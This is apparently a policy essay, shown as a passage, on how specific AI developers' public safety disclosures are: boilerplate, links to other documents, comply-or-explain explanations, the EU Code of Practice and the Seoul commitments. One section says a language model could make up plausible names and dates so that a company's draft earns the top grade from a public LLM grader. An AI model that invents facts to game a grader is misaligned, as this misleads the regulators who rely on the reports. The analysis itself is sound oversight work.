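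Two researchers read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms. They found broad boilerplate in every group. Large technology firms often blamed harm to society on other people's misuse of AI and rarely acknowledged their own part in it. Meta, for instance, warned that it might not have insight into how third parties use its AI. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, even though the sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

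Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic measure of boilerplate, so their study can't show whether it is more common in the US than in the UK. The silence on dangerous capabilities is also weak evidence about what developers do, because a 10-K has to cover risks that matter to the company and its investors, and some of the same developers discuss dangerous capabilities at length in their system cards.

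### Three answers about red-teaming

Suppose a regulator asks developers how they use red-teaming, which means testing a system by simulating attacks on it. Here are three invented answers, with the grade each would probably get on the Observatory's scale:

- *Boilerplate*: "We take a rigorous and comprehensive approach to red-teaming as part of our commitment to responsible AI."
- *Moderate*: "Before each major release, internal and external red-teamers test our models for cybersecurity, biological and child-safety risks."
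- *Substantive*: "In March 2026, six testers from Fernhill Labs tried to make the model help with cyberattacks. They got past its filters in 4% of attempts. We retrained the filters, and the rate fell to 1% before release."

A developer with no red team could publish the answer about a "rigorous and comprehensive approach" without technically lying. A regulator can conclude from that answer only that the developer knows what red-teaming is and thinks it should support the practice.

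The answer that lists three kinds of risk commits the developer to several facts. If the system card for the developer's next major release contains no biological testing, the regulator can ask about the contradiction. The answer doesn't tell the regulator how hard the testers tried or what they found. It scores zero on Hope and colleagues' measure, the same as the boilerplate, because it contains no name, number or date, but it is much more useful than that score suggests.

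The Fernhill Labs answer has four such details in 37 words, or 108 per thousand. That is about twice the median of 51 that *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) gives for US annual reports. The regulator can check these details with Fernhill Labs. It also learns that the filters still failed once in a hundred attempts, which could be serious if an attacker can try thousands of times.

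But the developer doesn't mention biological or child-safety testing in that answer. It may have done none, or it may have described only its best example. A detailed answer about one test is strong evidence about that test but almost none about the others, so a good form would ask for the full list of tests and the details of at least one.

### Why companies write vaguely

Vague text seems to put companies at a disadvantage. In one of two experiments in *Fruitless effort?*, nonprofessional investors judged a company more favourably when it gave a specific account of how it manages risk than when it gave none. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* found in controlled experiments that specific text made people more willing to invest when it dealt with the causes of a risk, because the uncertainty felt more knowable to them. Those participants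 were reacting to wording, so a regulator should be wary of being reassured by a precise account of a danger when the company may have done little about it.

If readers reward detail, companies that stay vague must have a reason. Jaworski and Sutton discuss versions of all four plausible explanations.

*The form encourages generic answers.* The first Hiroshima form set no page limit and no format, and Bogen and colleagues found that the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Many of its questions could be answered with little more than yes or no. Research on financial reporting is divided on whether requirements help. Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that boilerplate fell when countries made companies adopt international accounting standards. Dyer and colleagues found that the median US annual report doubled in length to nearly 50,000 words from 1996 to 2013, while boilerplate grew and specificity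 fell. Much of the change came from new requirements on three topics, including risk. Companies for which a requirement was less relevant often responded with especially generic text. An AI questionnaire that puts the same broad questions to every company could have the same result.

*Governance is immature.* A company that has only just set up a committee on AI risk has little to describe. The UK figure could have stayed at 10% even if companies became more specific with experience, because newcomers keep joining the group that mentions AI risk. To find out, a researcher would have to follow the companies that first mentioned it in 2023 and see how they write about it now.

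*Compliance is symbolic.* Some companies may mention AI risk mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. Of the 2025 UK reports that described the company's own use of AI, 33.8% did so substantively, compared with 10.4% of those that described AI risk. Companies can evidently be specific in an annual report when they want to be. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the top grade for risk requires both a mechanism and a response, while the top grade for AI use requires only naming a system and what it does.

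*Liability discourages detail.* US law protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they gave investors meaningful warnings. Congress made clear when it wrote the law that boilerplate would not be enough. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) uses published rulings in such lawsuits to test whether judges agree. Judges were less likely to find longer, less specific warnings inadequate. One judge, dismissing a case against Motorola, noted that the company's risk factors ran to more than eight pages. The SEC also sent fewer critical letters to companies whose wording resembled their competitors'.

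These findings are correlations, and the court rulings cover only companies that had been sued. Still, they suggest that lawyers who recommend vague text are giving sound advice, because a broad warning covers more of what might go wrong. AI safety reports aren't warnings to investors, but the same lawyers may review them.

Secrecy can also make disclosures less specific. Hope and colleagues found that companies with more to lose from revealing information to competitors wrote less specifically about risk. Companies may also have an innocent reason for using standard wording, since it saves work. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) links boilerplate to some efficiency gains in the documents that companies issue when they first sell shares to the public.

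#### Telling the explanations apart

A regulator can't choose between these explanations by reading the vague text more closely, since the text would look much the same under all of them. It has to change something and watch how the company responds, or look behind the text:

| Explanation | The form asks for dates and numbers | The company can answer in private | The regulator asks to see existing records |
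|---|---|---|---|
| The form invites vagueness | Answers become specific at once | Little change | Detailed records |
| Governance is immature | Answers stay vague, or the company admits gaps | Little change | Few records, most of them recent |
| Compliance is symbolic | The company cites policies but no results | Little change | Policies, but little sign that anyone uses them |
| Liability or secrecy deters detail | Answers stay vague | Answers become specific | Detailed records |

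Several causes can operate in the same company, so real results would be messier than this. A company with weak records might also give specific answers in private about the one thing it does well.

Researchers could already compare the 10-Ks and Hiroshima reports of Alphabet's Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which have all filed both. If fear of shareholder lawsuits makes these companies vague in their 10-Ks, they should write more specifically about the same risk in their Hiroshima reports. The comparison would have to allow for the documents' different purposes, because the OECD asks companies what they do about risks, while the SEC mainly asks what the risks are.

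A change in UK rules will soon provide another test. For financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026, boards that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code have to declare whether their most important internal controls worked. The Code doesn't bind companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms. If companies under the Code start to describe their AI controls in more detail and AIM companies don't, many of the companies under the Code probably had the information all along. The declaration also gives boards a reason to build controls, which could produce the same result, but that would take longer to show up in the reports.

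### When AI writes the answers

All these measures date from a time when vague text took less effort to write than specific text. Jaworski and Sutton cite a 2025 article by I. H.-Y. Chiu, who worries that companies will use generative AI to write the narrative parts of their reports, making the text a less reliable guide to what the company thinks. They don't estimate how much of their own sample AI wrote, so for now we can only reason about the effect on the measures.

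A language model can reword a standard paragraph for every company, which would lower the shared-phrase score without making the paragraphs more informative. If many companies use the same model with similar prompts, though, the score could rise even for companies that give informative answers. Rewording last year's text for this year's report also lowers the similarity between the two, so a company could appear to have updated its policies when it hasn't. A model can add names and dates just as easily.

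Grading by language model may be the easiest measure to game. Because the Observatory's prompts are public, a company can have a model grade its draft, ask it what is missing and revise the draft until it earns the top grade. The company might fill the gaps by gathering real facts, which is what a regulator wants, or the model might make up plausible ones.

Publishing the prompts is still worthwhile, because outsiders can't check the grades without them. A regulator can protect itself by picking a few specific claims at random each year, such as the test by Fernhill Labs, and asking the outside party the company named to confirm them. A company that expects such checks has a good reason to keep invented details out of its answers, whether a person or an AI writes them.

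## Answers that point to another document

A company can point to something it has already written instead of writing a new answer, and readers have to follow the reference to see whether it answers the question.

In the first 24 Hiroshima reports, Bogen and colleagues found that some companies answered the question and added a link for more detail, some gave a link in place of an answer, and the rest wrote nearly everything in the report itself. Large companies with many published documents tended to link the most, while smaller ones with less to link to usually answered directly. This connection with size is more an impression than a measurement, because Bogen and colleagues don't give the number of companies in each group and 18 of the 24 were large.

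Heavy linking is a poor sign of secrecy, since a company can't link to a policy it never published. Bogen and colleagues still find it paradoxical that some companies under intense public scrutiny, with plenty of capacity to answer, gave less detail in the form. They suggest that these companies prefer to use their own documents to manage what outsiders read. Companies may also link to save time. By early 2025 Anthropic had signed up to eight sets of voluntary commitments, and it kept one web page to cover them all. Separate answers for each organiser might also contradict each other.

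### How to resolve a cross-reference

A reader can handle every cross-reference in the same way:

1. Open the document and find the passage that the company meant.
2. Record the document's date and version, and the date on which the company filed its answer.
3. Check that the passage covers the same models and answers every part of the question.
4. Save a copy, because the company may change the page.
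5. Put the result into one of the classes in this table.

| Result | What the reader finds | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The passage answers every part of the question | The same as if the company had written it in the form, provided the version is the right one |
| Partial answer | The passage answers some parts | Credit those parts and treat each of the others as a blank |
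| General document | The text is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question | About as much as from a blank |
| Circular reference | The reference leads back to the question, or to another reference that does | Nothing yet, so search the rest of the report |
| Dead link | There is no document | Nothing about the practice, so ask the company for a copy |

The OECD checks that links open when it receives a report, so a dead link in a Hiroshima report probably means somebody moved or deleted the page later.

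An invented example shows why a reader needs to open the links. Suppose 100 developers have a programme for detecting insider threats, such as employees who steal model weights, and 100 don't. Fifty from each group answer a question about it with a link. The regulator can't learn anything about who has a programme from the use of a link alone, because both groups use links equally often. It then opens all 100 links and finds that 35 lead to a description of a programme. Of the other 65, 15 come from developers with a programme and 50 from developers without one, so a developer whose link doesn't lead to a description has a 77% chance of having no programme.

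### Anthropic's Transparency Hub

In its first Hiroshima report, Anthropic (2025) referred readers to its Transparency Hub, a group of pages on its website, in 36 of its 39 answers. The report is 10 pages long, compared with 28 for Google's, 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's, according to Bogen and colleagues. Most of Anthropic's links lead to a single page with no version number, but the company usually named the section to read, which saves readers from searching for it.

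Anthropic has since posted archived copies of that page for each half-year. The copy that is probably from early 2025 has the section headings the report cites, so its text should be close to what readers saw in April 2025. The date at the top, 19 November 2024, is unreliable because the page describes the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025.

Three of the references, followed to that copy, come out differently:

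- *Full answer*: The OECD asked whether companies use independent outside experts, and whether third parties can report risks to them. In the sections it cited, Anthropic names the evaluator METR and the UK and US government AI safety institutes. It also lists a disclosure policy, two bug bounty programmes and an email address for safety problems.
- *Partial answer*: A question on information security has five parts, including how often the company reviews its security measures and whether it has an insider threat detection programme. Anthropic pointed mainly to a section headed "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". It lists six practices there, one of them a "regular" review of threats, but doesn't give an interval. Insiders appear only in the heading.
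- *General document*: The OECD asked whether companies document the steps they take after a reported incident. The section that Anthropic cited covers how outsiders can report problems and has nothing about the records the company keeps.

OpenAI answered the last two questions in the form itself, writing that it has a dedicated insider threat team, logs its investigations of significant incidents and reviews their causes. These answers show that OpenAI disclosed more on these points, but they are much weaker evidence that Anthropic's practices are worse, especially if most leading developers have an insider threat programme.

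A reader also has to look beyond the section a company cites. Another part of the information security question asks how the company protects its model weights. Anthropic explains on the same page that access to its models requires two people's approval and multifactor authentication, but the explanation is under "Security During External Testing", a section it cited for a different question.

#### When the page changes

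The page at the same address now has different content. Anthropic last updated it on 23 July 2026, and the heading no longer includes the words "insider threat". The section on personal data has changed more. In the early 2025 copy, Anthropic wrote that by default it didn't train its models on anything users typed or received, including users of the free service. It now writes that customers can opt out of training through their account settings. Anyone who opens the link today to learn what Anthropic told the OECD about privacy in April 2025 will find the wrong policy.

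An old copy can also mislead readers. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic had to explain why it kept its whistleblowing policy private. It pointed to the hub's section on "post deployment monitoring" and added that it expected to share more soon. In the early 2025 copy, that section doesn't mention staff. The copy of 28 August 2025 describes three channels through which employees can raise safety concerns, one of them anonymous. A reader using the older copy would class the reference as a general document, but the newer copy makes it a partial answer, because it describes how staff can report concerns without explaining why the policy was private.

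Version numbers and dates make it much easier to tell which text an answer refers to. Anthropic cited its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, without a version number. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 2.1 to 31 March 2025 and version 2.2 to 14 May. The OECD's present site dates Anthropic's report 15 April and an earlier PDF dates it 22 April, but version 2.1 was in force on both dates. By July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4.

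### OpenAI's references

When asked how it classifies risks, OpenAI cited its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, without a version or date. It filed its Hiroshima report on 15 April 2025, the same day it published a new version of the framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Filing a week earlier could therefore have changed which version the answer referred to.

The answer mentions a scorecard for capabilities and for the risk that remains after safeguards. A scorecard was a central part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, so OpenAI seems to have been describing the older version, at least in part. OpenAI's new *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on three "Tracked Categories" of capability, including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a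 capability now has to meet five criteria to count as a risk, such as being measurable and able to cause irreversible harm. The answer gives no version number, so a reader can't tell which version's rules OpenAI was applying when it filed.

OpenAI was more precise about its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. It linked to the 12 February 2025 version, so readers should see the same text whenever they open it.

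A link to a system card can be better evidence than a summary written for the form. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations described their governance without clearly separating what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. A system card is less prone to this problem because it mainly reports tests that the developer has already run. OpenAI linked to the card for its GPT-4o model after writing that more than 100 outside testers, from 29 countries, had tried to make the model misbehave before launch. An outsider can check that claim against the card. However, the card covers only GPT-4o, so it is strong evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about how OpenAI tests everything else.

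OpenAI's references to its own answers are less reliable:

- The OECD asked whether companies take part in research projects and collaborations on AI safety, including tools for evaluating risk. OpenAI referred readers to its answer about labelling AI-generated content, which covers little of this. Two questions earlier, it had described its safety research, grants and academic partnerships. OpenAI gave the same reference for the question in between, where it does fit, so this may be a copying mistake.
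- The OECD asked whether companies show transparency through any *other* methods. OpenAI replied that it had answered this comprehensively in the four questions before. Since those are the methods that the word "other" excludes, the reply amounts to "no".
- On how it addresses risks across the life of a system, OpenAI wrote that it had partly answered in sections 1 and 2, although the question is itself in section 2. This reference is partly circular but harmless, because two detailed paragraphs follow it.

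### Copying the text into the answer

Microsoft put much more of the content in the form. To explain how it classifies risks, it set out the main points of its Frontier Governance Framework, including three capabilities that trigger extra checks: helping people build weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. It added that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. A reader can compare this answer with another company's without opening any links and, even if the framework changes, can still see what Microsoft told the OECD in April 2025.

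Microsoft's report is 60 pages long. Its first answer opens with several paragraphs about the company's general approach to AI, one of which appears twice in a row. Another answer refers readers to "Section 5D" for Microsoft's work on elections, but the form has no question 5D. Microsoft may have pasted the text from another document and forgotten to change the reference.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer inside the form, even if they have to copy and paste, and that they briefly explain what each link contains. They argue that copied text is useful even when practices are changing, because each report is a snapshot that readers can compare with the next year's. Copying takes the company little effort, and the burden falls mainly on readers, who have to work through long passages written for another purpose.

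Copying a vague passage from another document doesn't make it more informative. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which contains OpenAI's answers for the 2025 Transparency Index, begins with a question about how the company acquires its training data. OpenAI answered by quoting a passage from a system card and naming the section it came from. The passage lists broad sources, such as public information and data from partners and users, and the answer scored zero. Because OpenAI quoted the passage, readers could see how broad it was without opening the card, which is a good reason to ask companies for the text itself.

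A short answer with a precise reference would avoid most of these problems. A hypothetical answer might read, "Yes. A team of six monitors staff access to model weights and reviews its rules every quarter (Security Policy, version 2.3, 4 March 2026, section 5)." This commits the company to a "yes" and lets readers check the details without reading 60 pages. A company that already has the policy could write such an answer in a few minutes.

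The second round of Hiroshima reports will show whether the new form encourages answers that point to another document. The form has more tick boxes, so companies often have to choose an answer before they add a link. The OECD published the new reports from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 2 October 2026. Anthropic's report covers the second quarter of 2026, but the company edited its hub page on 23 July. If Anthropic linked to that page again, even readers who followed the link on publication day saw a later version than the one it had reported on.

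## Comply or explain and the quality of the explanation

A company that links to a policy or calls it confidential at least implies that it has one. Comply-or-explain rules also cover companies that openly depart from a code's recommendations. For about two decades, researchers have studied the reasons these companies give, mostly in the UK, where these rules began.

### How the rule works

The UK Corporate Governance Code grew out of a 1992 report by a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors and company reporting, now maintains it. Every company has to apply the code's broad principles but may depart from its detailed provisions, such as the one under which a chair should leave within nine years of joining the board. A London-listed company that departs from a provision has to say so in its annual report and give its reasons.

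The FRC reviews a sample of reports each year but leaves shareholders to judge the explanations. *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009) describes the reasoning. Rule-makers can't foresee every company's circumstances, so each company decides whether a provision suits it. Shareholders have money at stake, so they should want to read the explanation, and they can sell their shares if it doesn't convince them, which means the code needs no separate enforcer.

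Comply or explain depends on investors reading the explanations, and the evidence that they do is poor. There was some reason to expect the rule to work, because fund managers in a 2002 McKinsey survey said they would pay an average of 14% more for a well-governed company in Europe or North America.

### Departures without a reason

Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, followed 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. They checked eight provisions in each annual report, such as whether different people held the jobs of chair and chief executive. Companies complied in 8,712 of 10,288 cases. In 17% of the other 1,576 cases, or roughly 270, the company gave no reason at all, although the rule required one. (This is a share of departures, so it doesn't mean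 that 17% of companies kept quiet.)

The researchers then sorted the reasons that companies did give, calling a reason specific if it included facts about the company that a reader could check. The industrial group BBA, for example, said it hadn't chosen a senior independent director because three outside directors had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle. Reuters departed from the same provision a year later, and its reason counted as general because it wrote only that it considered the appointment unnecessary at present.

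For a typical provision, about 90 reports in 100 showed compliance. Of the other ten, two gave no reason, six gave a general one and two gave a specific one. Even two may overstate the number of good explanations, because the researchers didn't check whether the specific reasons made business sense.

Investors seem to have put little pressure on companies to do better. Most companies that departed from a provision repeated the same explanation every year until they switched to full compliance. The supermarket chain Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions and had no outside directors. Shareholders apparently didn't object while it performed well, and acted only after it bought a rival, Safeway, in 2004 and issued a series of profit warnings. The company appointed its first outside director in March 2005.

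A former fund manager who used to support comply or explain argues in *From principles to prosperity*, from the Institute of Directors (a British business group), that the problem has since grown. Large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and have few staff to discuss governance with them.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also compared share returns. Companies that complied with the code did not have significantly higher returns than companies that departed from it. Departing companies that gave specific reasons had about the same returns as those that complied. Together, these two groups outperformed companies that gave general reasons or none by more than 12% a year, after the researchers adjusted for company size and for share price relative to book value.

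I wouldn't put much weight on the 12%. The period included the collapse of technology shares, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't allow for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. Still, the result suggests that a reader can learn more from the quality of an explanation than from whether the company complied.

### How many explanations contain a reason

Seidl and colleagues read the compliance statements that 257 large listed companies, 129 in the UK and 128 in Germany, published in 2006. They found 708 departures and developed a classification from them:

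- *Pure disclosure*: the company names the departure and adds nothing.
- *Description without justification*: the company says what it does instead but not why.
- *Empty justification*: the company offers a sentence that looks like a reason but contains none.
- *Substantive justification*: the company gives an actual reason, such as its ownership structure, a director's sudden departure, a recent stock market listing or a principled objection to the provision.

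Of the British departures, about one in seven was pure disclosure, one in six was description without justification and 9% had an empty justification. Nearly 60% had a substantive justification. That is far more than the one in five that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found for most provisions, but the studies aren't directly comparable, because Seidl and colleagues looked at larger companies in a later year and counted a principled objection as a reason even if any company could have made it. The 30 largest British companies used such objections in 28% of their departures, and the 50 smallest in the sample in only 3%. Perhaps very large companies are more confident telling investors that the code is wrong.

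German law required companies to declare departures from the code but not to explain them, although the code itself recommended an explanation. Only 14% of the German companies complied in full, compared with 52% of the British ones, partly because the German code was longer, with 82 provisions to the British code's 48. The average German company departed from about 5% of the provisions and the average British company from about 2%. A single departure was therefore less unusual in Germany, and a weaker sign that something was wrong.

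A larger British study found less improvement than one might hope. *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) examined the explanations of FTSE 350 companies in 2004/5 and 2011/12. The study assessed quality by where the explanation appears, whether it names the provision, whether the company copied the explanation, how long it is, how hard it is to read, how specific it is, and whether the auditor raised a concern.

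Full compliance became much more common between the two periods, but 55% of companies in the first and 60% in the second failed to give specific explanations. About a quarter gave no explanation or an inadequate one. Some had corrected the departure by the end of the year and apparently felt no need to explain it, though the code applied for the whole year. No auditor raised an issue in either period, but auditors only had to check whether companies disclosed departures from nine provisions, not whether the reasons were good.

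Length was a poor guide to quality. Companies in the FTSE 250, the smaller members of the FTSE 350, wrote longer explanations in the second period (83 words on average, up from 71), but fewer of them were specific. Shrives and Brennan also ran 32 explanations for combining the roles of chair and chief executive through plagiarism software and found little copying. Where the explanations overlapped with other companies' text, it was mostly because both had used the code's wording.

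### When "we comply" says less than a departure

The FRC reviews 100 companies each year. According to its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), 73 disclosed at least one departure in the 2022 review, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Some of that fall probably reflects real change, since many companies used to depart from a provision on aligning executives' pensions with those of the workforce, and by 2025 only three did.

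*Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (FRC, 2026) reports, however, that several companies claimed full compliance when they had clearly departed from a provision without disclosing it. The regulator partly blames investors and their advisers, who have come to treat departures with suspicion. Companies respond by declaring full compliance in standard wording, even where another arrangement would suit them better.

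The latest figures, however, show a rise in departures. In FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), published in November, 39 of the 100 companies had departed from at least one provision. The FRC welcomed this but still found the quality of explanations inconsistent. Little can be concluded from a one-year rise, because this was the first review under a new version of the code and the companies in the sample change.

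The FRC considers an explanation better evidence of good governance than box-ticking. It has an interest in defending the flexibility of its own code, but *The UK Corporate Governance Code Principle of 'Comply or Explain'* (Roberts, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020) also argues that visible compliance is not a reliable sign of an effective board. A company that rebuilt its board to meet the code and one that misread the provision can both write "We comply", which gives a reader nothing to check except the claim itself. A company that explains a departure properly has to reveal facts about itself and admit something that readers may hold against it, which a careless company would rather avoid.

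A reasoned departure is more informative than "we comply", but it doesn't mean the company is better run. In the share-return data, companies that gave specific reasons for departing did about as well as those that complied. A regulator can reasonably treat both groups alike and save its questions for companies that depart without giving a proper reason.

### A short test for explanations

The FRC's guidance lists five qualities of a good explanation. The company should describe the background, give a convincing rationale, consider the risks and how it reduces them, state whether and when it intends to comply, and write so that readers can understand and be persuaded. Whether an explanation persuades is a matter of judgement, so two readers may well disagree. Someone who has to sort several hundred answers can start with three questions that are easier to settle:

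1. Does the company give a reason that is specific to it?
2. Does it describe what it does instead?
3. Does it say when the departure will end, or that it is permanent?

The FRC's 2025 review includes two explanations from companies that skipped the outside review of the board's performance that the code recommends every three years. In the FRC's paraphrase, one company said it had used an internal questionnaire designed to keep answers anonymous, and considered this enough to get honest feedback. The FRC presents the other company's explanation as a more robust example.

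| Question | Short explanation | Longer explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reason | No. Any company could say that its questionnaire was sufficient | Yes. The board's membership had changed a great deal over three years |
| Alternative practice | Yes. An anonymous internal questionnaire | Yes. Internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024, with an outside firm's survey |
| Time limit | None | Partial. The board would decide during 2025 how to carry out that year's review |

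The longer explanation is clearly better, but the test shows a weakness in it. The outside review was due in 2021, and the board had put it off every year since for much the same reason. The company promised a decision in 2025, not a review. A board that keeps changing could use this explanation indefinitely, so a reader should check whether last year's report gave the same reason.

The test works just as well on AI safety questions. Suppose a form recommends outside testing before every release, and a developer answers: "No outside team tested this model, because it is a smaller version of one that an outside team tested in March. Our own staff repeated the March tests on it. An outside team will test our next full-size model before its release in September." The answer is "no", but it passes on all three counts, and a regulator can check each part. "We follow industry best practice on external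 testing" sounds better but fails on all three. The regulator might still disagree with the first developer's reason, since a smaller model isn't automatically a safer one.

Comply or explain would be harder to apply to AI safety than to company boards, because it isn't clear who would judge the explanations. Shareholders lose money when a board fails, yet even they seem to have paid little attention to boards' explanations. Many people an unsafe model could harm own no shares in the developer, so they can't vote on its directors.

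### Signing the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a choice much like the British one, because a developer that doesn't sign can still show by other means that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The European Commission suggested in its July 2025 guidelines that such a developer could compare its own measures with those in the code, which is close to explaining a departure from it.

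A developer that declines to sign gives its explanation to the Commission and, unlike a company listed in London, doesn't have to publish its reasons. Outsiders may learn only that it declined. Developers also accept or reject whole chapters, so a refusal doesn't show which measures they object to.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to developers of the most capable models. When the Commission published its list of signatories at the start of August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

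Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond what the AI Act requires, and would hold back AI in Europe. xAI said it supported AI safety but called the copyright rules overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Google had similar worries about slower deployment, copyright and the exposure of trade secrets, but it signed.

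There is a reasonable case for refusing to sign. If the code demands more than the law, a developer that signs takes on obligations its competitors can avoid, and it may not know how officials will interpret them. Treating refusal as suspicious would also make a voluntary code compulsory, much as investors' suspicion has done to the British code. A company that doesn't intend to follow the code is more honest if it doesn't sign. Companies that feel they have to say yes may falsely claim full compliance, as the FRC has found.

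A developer that believes the code goes beyond the Act should be able to list the measures that do, but Kaplan's announcement named none. As a public explanation, it fails every part of the short test, because it gives only a general reason, describes no alternative practice and sets no time limit. xAI's partial signature is a little more informative, because it shows which chapters the company rejects. Either company may have given the Commission a much fuller account, which would matter more than a public statement.

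### Does refusing to sign predict weaker practice?

Wan and colleagues' 2025 Transparency Index offers the most direct comparison. Signatories of the code scored slightly higher than non-signatories, and most of the difference came from "downstream" questions, such as what a company discloses about its usage policies. This is weak evidence about transparency and even weaker evidence about safety.

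Individual companies don't fit the pattern well. Meta refused to sign and is in a middle group in the index that averages 36 points out of 100. Mistral signed everything and is in the bottom group, which averages 15. Meta also scored higher than Mistral in the AI Safety Index of summer 2026. xAI signed only the safety chapter, yet it did badly in both indices.

Safety frameworks show a similar pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Both signed the EU code in full. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria, so the private versions may be better than the public ones.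 Cohere also may not have a model capable enough for the code's safety chapter to apply.

There are too few refusals to estimate a likelihood ratio. Meta is the only large Western developer to have publicly refused the whole code, and Alibaba and DeepSeek may have stayed out because of their view of the European market. The few cases suggest a ratio close to 1 for weak safety practice, so whether a company signed shouldn't much change a regulator's opinion of it. A regulator would learn far more from the non-signers' explanations. If the Commission published even a summary of how each non-signer meets the duties, outsiders could apply the short test to it.

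### The exceptions in the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to publish safety frameworks and to be transparent with the public about how they carry out the commitments. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. It should still share the details with trusted parties, such as its home government.

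The exceptions for details that would help attackers or competitors are both sensible, but a company doesn't have to say when it is using one. In the UK, a company that departs from the governance code must name the provision. Under the Seoul commitments, a company can leave a subject out of its framework without explanation, and readers have to guess whether it is protecting security, protecting commercial information, or has nothing to publish. The likelihood ratio for an unexplained omission would be higher if companies said which exception they were relying on and who had received the details, because fewer careful companies would then leave omissions unexplained.

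Even without such marks, a reader can ask whether an exception could plausibly apply. Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 18% across the 12 frameworks, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Developers often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Secrecy could explain why a framework leaves out some details about how a company protects its model weights, but it can't easily explain why the framework doesn't say who makes the final decision on whether to stop.

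The same is true of internal oversight. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic describes a similar role in some detail. Naming that role doesn't help anyone build a weapon or copy a product, so neither exception covers leaving it out.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a framework may not match what the company does, so a developer could have a risk officer and an audit team that its framework never mentions. Lawyers may prefer to leave such details out because, under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. But the developer could answer a direct question about a risk officer in one sentence, and a refusal would give the regulator better grounds for suspicion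 than the omission does.

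## Answers that disappear or arrive late

Readers can't tell whether a developer has an audit team if its safety framework has never mentioned one. They can infer more if last year's framework described the team and this year's leaves it out. They know the developer had a team, understood that outsiders wanted to know about it and was willing to tell them, so either the team no longer exists or the developer has a new reason to keep quiet.

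In the economic model where only some companies hold the information, silence is stronger evidence of an embarrassing answer when a company has answered before. If half of all developers measure the energy they use to train a model, silence is only twice as likely when the figure is embarrassing as when it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 2). If a developer published its figure last year and there is a 95% chance that it measured again, the ratio is 20, and silence raises the probability of an embarrassing figure from 50% to 95%.

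Real withdrawals are weaker evidence than that. For the US health plans that stopped publishing their quality scores, no ratio was higher than 7. In the model, disclosure itself does a company no harm, but a real company may withdraw a good figure because competitors have started using it or someone has sued.

Before drawing any conclusion, a regulator also has to check that the organiser asked the same question in both years, as the best-known decline in AI reporting shows.

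### The fall in the Transparency Index

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but cautions that the 2025 edition was the first to change the criteria. The list of companies also changed.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 developers, and Wan and colleagues scored only nine of them again. The other five had averaged about 63, and one of them, the group behind the open coding model StarCoder, had the top score of 85. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, each scored 32 or less, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and averaged 21.5.

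Changing one thing at a time shows where the 17 points went:

| Step | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| Leave out the five that Wan and colleagues didn't score in 2025 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| Replace the other nine developers' 2024 scores with their 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Add the four newcomers | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from the change in companies, which is no evidence that any company became more secretive. The other six come from these nine:

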